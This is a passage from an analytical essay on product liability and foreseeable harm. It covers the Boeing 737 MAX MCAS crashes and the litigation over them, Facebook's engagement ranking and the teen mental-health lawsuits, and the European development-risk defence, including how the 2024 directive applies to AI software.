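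- **8:41.** The stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, and with the power off, the pilots could move it only by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried and said it was not working. The engines were still at take-off power, and at such high speed the air was probably pressing on the tail too hard for him to turn the wheel.
- **8:43.** Both pilots pulled on their columns. They apparently restored the power, because the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time, and the aircraft crashed within half a minute, killing all 157 people aboard.

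China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March, after the other major regulators.

### Whether trained pilots should have coped

Boeing argued that pilots already knew how to handle the only way MCAS could fail. The Lion Air crew who landed safely had never heard of MCAS either, which supports this argument. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. This was true of the Ethiopian crew, who left the engines at high power and did not fully trim the aircraft before cutting power to the stabiliser.

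But the failure looked different from the one in the checklist. A runaway stabiliser usually keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped each time the pilots trimmed and then started again. The faulty sensor also set off warnings about a stall, airspeed and altitude, which gave the pilots more problems to consider. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of an MCAS failure had left out these warnings, so the four-second reaction time came from an easier situation than the one the pilots faced. The crew that survived also had an extra pilot, who could watch without having to fly.

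The Lion Air pilots could not look up MCAS because Boeing had removed it from the manual. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, an Associated Press story in the Samoa Observer, reports the Indonesian finding that nobody had told them how to respond quickly when MCAS malfunctioned. The Ethiopian pilots had a better chance because their airline had passed on Boeing's bulletin, but reading instructions is much less useful than practising the emergency in a simulator. Lion Air had considered simulator training for the MAX in 2017, but Boeing persuaded the airline that it was unnecessary.

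Better pilots might have saved either aircraft, but this is a poor defence for Boeing. The company relied on pilots as the main safeguard against a faulty sensor, so it should have allowed for ordinary mistakes and given them the information they needed. It can fairly criticise the pilots for misusing what they knew, but not for lacking information it had withheld.

### How investigators divided the blame

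Indonesia's final report listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the missing information in the manual, the badly calibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's performance. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) describes Boeing as the catalyst but notes that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. The chief investigator told reporters, "Everything points back to the manufacturer".

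Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, blamed MCAS. The American and French investigators, who had taken part in the inquiry, objected that it didn't adequately cover the crew's performance. The Americans also thought a bird had probably broken the sensor, whereas the Ethiopians attributed the failure to an electrical fault. Each country had an airline or manufacturer to protect, but they all agreed that MCAS had acted on false data.

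The House report blamed both Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the report's main themes. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, where employees checked the company's work on the agency's behalf. One of these employees had approved the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. Delegation gives a regulator access to engineers who know the aircraft well, but it works only if those engineers report problems to the regulator.

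Boeing replied, accurately, that it had told the FAA about MCAS many times and had called it new. But an international panel of regulators found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments, so no one at the agency could easily see the whole danger. The FAA's own draft review found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA officials who set pilot training. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines. In return, the government deferred the prosecution and agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met the terms.

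Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and said Boeing's engineers had not told him about the more powerful MCAS. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. The verdict shows how hard it can be to blame one person when knowledge is spread across a company, though it did not clear Boeing. Even the MAX's chief engineer told the House committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

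The victims' families challenged the 2021 agreement because prosecutors had made it without consulting them. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in 2022 that this had violated their rights, according to *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), written by the families' lawyer. The judge could not offer them a remedy, but he later wrote that Boeing's offence "may properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history".

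In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the government offered a new deal without a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists Boeing's costs as a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for safety and compliance.

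O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal did not secure the necessary accountability. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. More than 60 families supported the deal, according to Boeing's lawyer, but others appealed. A federal appeals court unanimously rejected their case on 31 March 2026, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports.

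### The civil verdicts

Boeing settled most of the families' lawsuits. In 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash and agreed not to blame the pilots or the airline, while the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Juries in the trials since then have therefore had to decide only how much compensation Boeing owes, not what it should have foreseen.

In November 2025 the first jury awarded $28.45 million to a victim's husband. In May 2026 another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American. In August a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an Irish-born UN employee, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). Two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash then remained, and the last one over the Lion Air crash had ended in February, according to Știrile ProTV's *Boeing,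 obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime*.

Boeing has done better in lawsuits brought by businesses and investors. The Polish airline LOT sued for $250 million over income it lost while the MAX was grounded, alleging that Boeing had misrepresented the aircraft. A Seattle jury found for Boeing in May 2026 (Khaleej Times, *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit*, 2026). An appeals court reversed a ruling that let shareholders sue as a group over claims that Boeing concealed safety problems, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

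### Withheld information

When MCAS received a false reading, it behaved as Boeing had designed it to, whereas the Therac-25 had programming errors that its maker did not know about. An engineer could work out from the design that a sensor stuck at a steep angle would trigger MCAS repeatedly, and could find out in a simulator how hard this was to control. Boeing may still have sincerely underestimated the danger. The House committee found it difficult to say whether the company had deliberately deceived anyone or merely shown poor judgement. In either case the danger was foreseeable, and leaving MCAS out of the manual was a failure to warn.

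Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column. After the crashes, Boeing gave the MAX similar protections, including comparing both sensors and limiting MCAS to one activation each time the angle became too steep. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, and the FAA made this a condition of the aircraft's return to service that November.

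## Social media ranking algorithms

Social media companies use ranking algorithms to choose which posts or videos each user sees first. Facebook's system learned from users' behaviour which posts they would respond to, and it promoted angry posts because they drew many responses. Nobody at Facebook had written a rule to promote them. Facebook had to watch the system at work to find out what it had learned, whereas AECL and Boeing could in principle have found their faults by reading the code or the design.

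In January 2018 Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Facebook's work on civic engagement, wrote that people were using the platform in "unforeseen ways with societal repercussions that were never anticipated". Internal records show that other employees anticipated some of these repercussions and measured others as they happened. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube were negligent towards a young user. Both companies have appealed.

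### How engagement ranking works

A Facebook user's friends, groups and pages may publish far more in a day than anyone could read. The ranking system puts these posts in order:

1. It collects the posts that the user could see.
2. For each post, a statistical model estimates the chance that this user will like it, comment on it or share it. The model has learned these chances from records of what people did with earlier posts.
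3. The system multiplies each chance by a weight, which reflects how much the company values that action, and adds up the results.
4. The posts with the highest totals go to the top.

The score is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …, where each p is the predicted chance of an action and each w is its weight. The model predicts the chances, but people at the company choose the weights. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published weights that Facebook had used in 2018. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five and a substantial comment for 30.

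For example, the system might have to rank a friend's holiday photo and a post attacking a political party. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are Facebook's.

| Action | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Attack: chance | Attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 5% | 1.50 |
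| Total | | | 0.90 | | 2.05 |

The user is eight times as likely to like the photo, yet the attack scores more than twice as many points. Most of its lead comes from comments, and the formula gives an insulting comment the same 30 points as a congratulatory one. If the company stopped counting angry emojis, the attack would still outscore the photo, 1.55 to 0.90. If it also cut the weight of a comment to five, the photo would score higher, 0.65 to 0.30. Real systems use many more predictions and adjust the scores, for example based on how close two users are.

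Facebook could test a new formula on a small random group of users and compare them with everyone else, whereas de Havilland would have had to sacrifice a complete cabin. Facebook already knew that feeds could affect people's mood. In January 2012 its researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words in their own posts, though the effect was tiny.

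### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends. He said the change should be good for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The *Journal* also found a commercial motive, since users had been commenting and posting less. The two motives are compatible, and it was reasonable to think people would enjoy seeing more from their friends.

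Some warnings came before the change. A 2016 internal presentation attributed 64 per cent of joins to extremist groups to Facebook's own recommendations. In 2017, when the company began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, an employee wrote that favouring controversial posts could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied that this was possible, according to the *Washington Post*.

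Facebook received more warnings after the change. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told the company that its new formula was rewarding his site's most divisive material. Facebook's data scientists agreed that the approach had had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In April 2019 an internal report described complaints from European political parties, which were posting more negative material because it now reached more people. One party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent.

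Staff also proposed removing the extra points for posts likely to pass through long chains of sharers, and had tried this on posts about health and politics. In April 2020 Zuckerberg declined to extend the change to other posts if it would materially reduce the interactions the company was trying to increase. That September Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and violent content and were no less active on the site.

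Facebook replied, correctly, that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed and that a ranking change was not their source. But the warnings concerned a narrower harm, the spread of angry and misleading posts. The records call for some caution because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, chose which ones to copy and disclose. Employees of a large company write many memos raising concerns, and some of the concerns turn out to be wrong, but Facebook's own measurements had confirmed this concern by 2019. By the standard of the second Wagon Mound case, Facebook should have acted sooner, because at least one precaution turned out to have almost no downside for the company.

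### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against Facebook concerns Myanmar, where for many people Facebook was effectively the whole internet. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. In November 2018 Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence.

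Facebook had received warnings about Myanmar. Aela Callan, an Australian journalist, raised hate speech there with a senior Facebook executive in November 2013. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform risked playing the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters later found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese.

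These warnings mostly concerned posts that Facebook failed to remove, and the role of ranking is harder to establish. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya, which is plausible for a system that counts comments and shares. But nobody ran an experiment in Myanmar to test this, and the army's hidden network of pages would have reached many people however Facebook ranked its feed. The 2018 ranking change cannot have contributed to the attacks of August 2017, because it came later.

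### Internal research on teenagers

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published Instagram's research on its teenage users. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another, from March 2020, Instagram made 32 per cent of the girls who already felt bad about their bodies feel worse.

The second description is more accurate. Meta pointed out that the survey asked teenagers who were already struggling what they thought Instagram did to them, and that on 11 of 12 problems more of the girls said it helped than said it hurt. Some of the other research involved only about 40 people. Asking people what made them unhappy is a poor way to find a cause, but their answers are still credible evidence of a possible harm, which is enough for an early warning. Meta published the slides only after the newspaper had described them.

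A better test came in 2020, when Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the project. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed, since participants who expected to feel better might have reported that they did. The objection is reasonable, but Meta could have designed a better study to address it.

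The disclosures also started much of the litigation. The states' federal lawsuit against Meta followed the 2021 reports (Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram in teen addiction*, 2026). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in that case that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted in public (WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). In Tennessee's separate case, the attorney general complained that despite all this research the public "warning never came" (Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). A Meta safety executive told the same jury that she could not rule out addiction to Instagram but had seen evidence only of "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It,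 Jury Told*).

### Experiments on ranked feeds

The largest experiments found little effect on political attitudes. For three months around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, with Meta's cooperation, gave randomly chosen users a feed with the newest posts first. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the sites. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less abusive language on Facebook. Their political views and their dislike of the other party hardly changed. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or cut the number of posts from like-minded sources did not reduce polarisation either.

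These results are good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months will not make them less partisan. They cannot show what would have happened if everyone had used a different feed for ten years, because politicians and publishers would have written different posts. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the ordinary feed used for comparison contained less misinformation than usual.

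Later studies of Twitter (now X) found larger effects. In an experiment published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking showed to about 800 users with those in a chronological feed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them, which is direct evidence that predicting engagement can differ from predicting what people want.

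Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested changes to a social media feed without the company's permission. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down in the feed. After ten days, people shown fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people shown more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compared a two-point shift to about three years of change in such feelings in the United States. The effect is small, though this comparison makes it sound large, and nobody knows how long it would last.

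In 2026 Germain Gauthier and colleagues published an experiment on nearly 5,000 American users of X, who used either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved users' opinions on some political questions to the right. Turning it off did not move opinions back, apparently because users kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had shown them. Neither change affected hostility between the parties. If early exposure changes whom people follow, the 2020 experiments may have missed an effect by switching off the algorithms only after that had happened.

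### The dispute over adolescents' mental health

American teenagers' mental health worsened as smartphones spread. The share of high-school girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge attribute much of the change to social media. Critics such as Candice Odgers reply that studies mostly show correlations, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

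In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and Twenge object that this figure combines boys with girls and television with social media, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

Studies that can better identify causes point to some harm. Facebook reached American colleges at different dates between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri and colleagues could compare students who had access with students who did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a small effect. In 2020 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid about 35,000 adults to stop using Facebook or Instagram for either one week or six. The longer break improved their emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations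 for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, and the Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of ranking on children. The colleges got Facebook before it had a ranked feed, and Allcott's participants were adults who gave up the whole service. The US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. Social media could still seriously harm a minority of adolescents even if its average effect is near zero. The evidence justifies warning parents and heavy users much more clearly than it justifies blaming Instagram for a national trend.

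### The Los Angeles verdict

The first addiction lawsuit to reach a jury concerned one such user. The plaintiff, identified as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 at the trial. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications, as Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled before the trial.

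On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in how they designed or operated their platforms, that they knew or should have known this was likely to be dangerous for minors, and that they had failed to give adequate warnings. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000 (Mealey's' *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)).

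The companies mainly disputed the cause of Kaley's illness. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched its endless feed of short videos for about a minute a day on average. But she had to prove only that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, so she could win even if other causes had contributed. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently disagreed with the rest.

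The jury's finding about knowledge counters any claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The finding is stronger for her later years online than for her first, because she joined Instagram around 2015 and the slides about teenage girls date from 2019 and 2020. Meta's duty to warn her could still have grown as that research came in.

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), published by the plaintiff's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes her order. She held that Meta had never adequately warned young users about its design features, and that the evidence supported a finding of "willful and conscious disregard" for their safety. Like the appeal court in Borel, she decided whether the jury was entitled to reach its verdict, not whether she agreed with it.

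### Content and design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law of 1996, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. A website therefore generally cannot be held liable for a user's libellous comment, unlike a newspaper that prints a libellous letter. Because of this protection, Kaley's lawyers based her case on the design of the platforms. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos and to consider only features such as the endless feed.

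Meta and Google argue that a platform's features can't be separated from the posts it shows, because nobody would become addicted to an endless feed of blank pages. They say any harm from the features comes from delivering other people's posts, and that choosing and arranging posts is what publishers do. They also argue that the First Amendment protects those choices as speech, citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated platforms' selection and moderation of posts as protected expression.

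Kuhl answered that there was substantial evidence that the features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content", as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. According to Mondaq, she also held that *Moody* did not address harm from design features. The same article predicts that plaintiffs suing AI companies over chatbots will copy the focus on design.

The line between harm from design and harm from content is fairly clear for notifications at night, which would wake a child regardless of their content. It is much less clear for ranking, because an algorithm that promotes angry posts does harm through the content of those posts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits, held in 2023 that Section 230 protects the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement. The Los Angeles verdict is therefore weak evidence that a company can be liable for its ranking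 formula.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms from claims over what their algorithms recommend. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* describes *M.P. v. Meta*, in which the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook from a claim that its recommendations had radicalised a mass shooter. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, about a ten-year-old girl who died copying a video that the app had recommended, the Third Circuit treated the recommendation as TikTok's own conduct. It reasoned that if arranging posts is a platform's own speech under *Moody*, the result is no longer just someone else's information. The companies can fairly reply that Congress passed Section 230 largely to protect services that edit what users post. But the Supreme Court expressly left open in *Moody* whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to how users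 behave, which is close to how engagement ranking works.

### Other trials and the appeals

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The case rested on the state's consumer protection law and concerned what Meta told the public about safety more than how it ranked posts. Investigators had posed as children online and recorded the sexual approaches they received. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people, and the company said it would appeal (WXXI News, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M to address kids'*, 2026). A separate $25 billion penalty in October concerned statements about privacy and hate speech, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico after jury finds company*.

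On 26 August, in the second week of the federal trial, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $17 billion over ten years. It denied the allegations but agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, an independent auditor and an optional feed without personalised ranking. The election experiments suggest that young people who choose this feed will spend less time on it but may see more unreliable posts. About $5 billion of the settlement depends on similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026).

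A second Los Angeles trial, over two other teenagers' claims, ended in settlements on 2 November before opening statements. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. School districts have had less success in the state courts. *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026) reports that a California appeals court refused that month to revive four districts' negligence and nuisance claims. The first federal trials of school districts' claims are due in February 2027, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026).

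No appeals court has yet ruled on the Los Angeles verdict, which Meta and YouTube appealed in July. In August the Ninth Circuit declined to decide how Section 230 applies to some 2,400 federal lawsuits, because the section is a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains. The companies must therefore go through trials before they can appeal on that point. If they win on Section 230 or the First Amendment, they will escape liability even for harms they foresaw.

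## The legal defence for defects science could not discover

Lawmakers introduced strict product liability partly so that injured people would not have to argue about what the maker should have known. In most of Europe, however, the development-risk defence still lets a maker avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. The defence is hard to win, because it is not enough to show that the maker and its competitors were unaware of the defect. The European Union has kept the defence in a new law that covers AI systems, whose behaviour their makers often cannot predict.

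### From thalidomide to the 1985 directive

The thalidomide scandal was used to argue for strict liability, because some families could not prove negligence, and against it, because manufacturers feared paying for injuries that no test could have predicted. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* describes the defence as limiting drug makers' liability in reaction to the scandal.

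West Germany's 1976 Medicines Act, by contrast, made drug companies liable for development risks, so a company may have to pay for a serious side effect even if no scientist could have found it before the drug went on sale. In return, the Act caps the damages. It also requires companies to arrange insurance or similar cover in advance.

The European Commission's first draft directive, in September 1976, also included no defence and would have made manufacturers liable even for undetectable defects. The European Parliament asked for an exemption in 1979, but a later draft returned to the original rule. By then, Britain's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, and a royal commission under Lord Pearson had both recommended against a defence. Pearson's commission warned that a defence would leave a gap through which "the victims of another thalidomide disaster might easily slip". Several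 governments, including Britain's, still wanted the defence, and the directive needed every government's agreement.

Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive excused a producer who proved that scientific and technical knowledge, when he put the product into circulation, could not have revealed the defect, but Article 15(1)(b) let each country exclude this defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for medicines and food, and France for blood products. If another drug had caused harm like thalidomide's, a Spanish family could have claimed without arguing over whether science could have revealed the defect, while a British family might have lost because no test would have shown the danger.

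### Whose knowledge counts

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 worded the defence more generously to producers than the directive did. The defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took Britain to the Court of Justice, arguing that this turned strict liability back into negligence, because a firm could escape liability by showing that its competitors could not have been expected to find the defect either.

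In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), the court dismissed the Commission's complaint but interpreted the directive strictly. A producer must prove that the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced, could not have revealed the defect. The producer's own knowledge and its industry's usual practices are irrelevant. Britain won mainly because the Commission could not show that British courts would apply the Act in a way that conflicted with this interpretation. The standard is close to the expert knowledge that the *Borel* court demanded of asbestos manufacturers, and much stricter than the good practice that excused de Havilland.

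The court added that the knowledge must have been accessible. Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised it, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could not be expected to know about that research. This exception has probably shrunk since 1997, because machine translation makes foreign research much easier to read, as Izquierdo Grau points out.

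Tesauro was less forgiving about scientific disagreement, and thought a risk stopped being unforeseeable once a single isolated scientist had suggested it, whatever the majority believed. On that view, Rowland and Molina's 1974 paper would have ended the defence for CFCs as soon as it was published. The rule would protect victims from an industry that waits for consensus, but it would also give weight to scientists who turn out to be right for bad reasons. The court did not expressly adopt his view.

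### Infected blood and known risks

The leading English case, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified hepatitis virus. Scientists identified it in the late 1980s, and Britain began screening all donations in September 1991. Before there was a test, the blood authorities could not tell which bags were infected, and they argued in court that this made the defect in any particular bag undiscoverable.

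Mr Justice Burton rejected the argument, holding that the defence covers only risks that nobody knows about. Once a producer knows that some of its products will be infected, it supplies them at its own risk, even if it cannot identify which ones. He also held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, whether or not the authorities could have avoided the infections.

Other European courts have disagreed with each other about this. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court took much the same view as Burton in a case about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a crack the bottler had not found. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because no test could detect the virus so soon after the donor had caught it.

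Burton's rule makes sense if the aim is compensation. A producer that knows about a risk can insure against it, raise its price or warn its customers, even if it cannot find the faulty item, while a producer that has never heard of the risk cannot. The rule seems harsh on a blood service, which could not stop supplying hospitals while it waited for a test. Burton ruled only that the service should bear the cost instead of the patients, and did not find that it had behaved badly.

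### Beshada and Feldman

American courts faced the same problem when manufacturers failed to warn of dangers they claimed were unknowable. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this defence from asbestos companies. It treated them as having known about the danger, whether or not anyone could have known at the time.

The court reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research. This incentive matters because the state of knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on research. The court also wanted to avoid trials about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier, which it expected to be expensive and to confuse juries. The later asbestos trials supported this concern, since each new jury could reach its own conclusion about the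 same history.

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the court changed direction. A woman's teeth had turned grey because her father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin when she was very young. The court ruled that a drug company has to warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about from the information reasonably available. But it held the company to an expert's standard and required the company to prove that the information had not been available.

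The court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances rather than overruling it, so New Jersey's drug makers could plead that a danger was unknowable but its asbestos makers could not. This difference is hard to justify in principle. Drugs are more useful than asbestos, but a patient with an unforeseeable injury needs compensation as much as an insulation worker does. Most American states now follow *Feldman* and require manufacturers to warn only of knowable dangers.

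### Arguments for and against the defence

The usual argument for the defence is that companies would develop fewer new products if they had to pay for dangers nobody could discover. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives protecting innovation as a reason for the defences in the British Act. Companies kept selling in Finland and Luxembourg without the defence, but this is only a partial test of the argument because both markets are too small to influence what a global company develops.

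Supporters also argue that nobody can insure an unknown risk, because insurers set their prices from past losses. In 1976, for example, insurers refused to cover the makers of the American swine flu vaccine, and the vaccination campaign went ahead only after Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. But German drug makers have insured their development risks since the late 1970s. These examples suggest that companies can insure unknown risks if the law limits how much they might have to pay.

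One argument for the defence is that it is unfair to make a careful company pay for harm it could not have prevented. This is a good reason not to blame the company, but a weaker reason to leave the loss with the injured person, who knew even less and made no profit from the product. A new product is to some extent an experiment on its first users, and under the defence they bear the loss if it fails, usually without having agreed to take part.

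The defence also rewards industries that do little research. A single firm gains nothing by ignoring published science, because courts judge it by the most advanced knowledge. But a whole industry can benefit if the research does not exist. The makers of asbestos and leaded petrol paid for much of the research on their own products, and the asbestos companies removed an animal test result from a published report. This incentive to avoid or suppress research is the best argument against the defence, and it is strongest for products that only their makers have the access or the money to study.

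### Directive 2024/2853

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, but not for purely financial loss or discrimination.

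The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can demand relevant evidence from the company, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely, so someone injured by an AI system does not have to explain how the system works.

Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risk defence and writes the 1997 court ruling's objective standard into the text. Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended on what scientists knew when the product went into circulation. The main change in the new directive is that the defence also depends on what they knew while the product remained under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates.

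Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January, a researcher publishes evidence of a dangerous fault in it in June, and the fault injures someone in September. Under the old rule, only knowledge from January would count, so the company might escape liability. Under the new rule, the June research also counts, so the company will probably have to pay if it has not corrected the fault.

Article 11 refers to the time of release "or" the period of control, which a company might read as a choice between them. The preamble does not settle the matter, because one paragraph mentions only the period of control and another repeats both alternatives. But the company's reading is weak, since it would make the reference to control pointless. The article also does not state when the period ends if the company still updates the product after the injury. A court should count only the knowledge available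 by the time of the injury, because the accident itself often reveals the defect, and counting what it reveals would make the defence almost useless for software.

Article 11(2) abolishes a different defence for software that the manufacturer controls. The developer can no longer argue that the defect arose only after release, for example because the system went on learning, though it can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The preamble suggests a stricter rule, under which a manufacturer would remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". But a preamble only helps courts to interpret the articles, and no article removes the development-risk defence for AI developers.

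Individual countries can exclude the defence within limits. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have ended that right, but the governments restored it in a narrower form. Under Article 18, a country can keep its existing exclusions if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must cover specific categories of product, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary, and the country must usually wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion.

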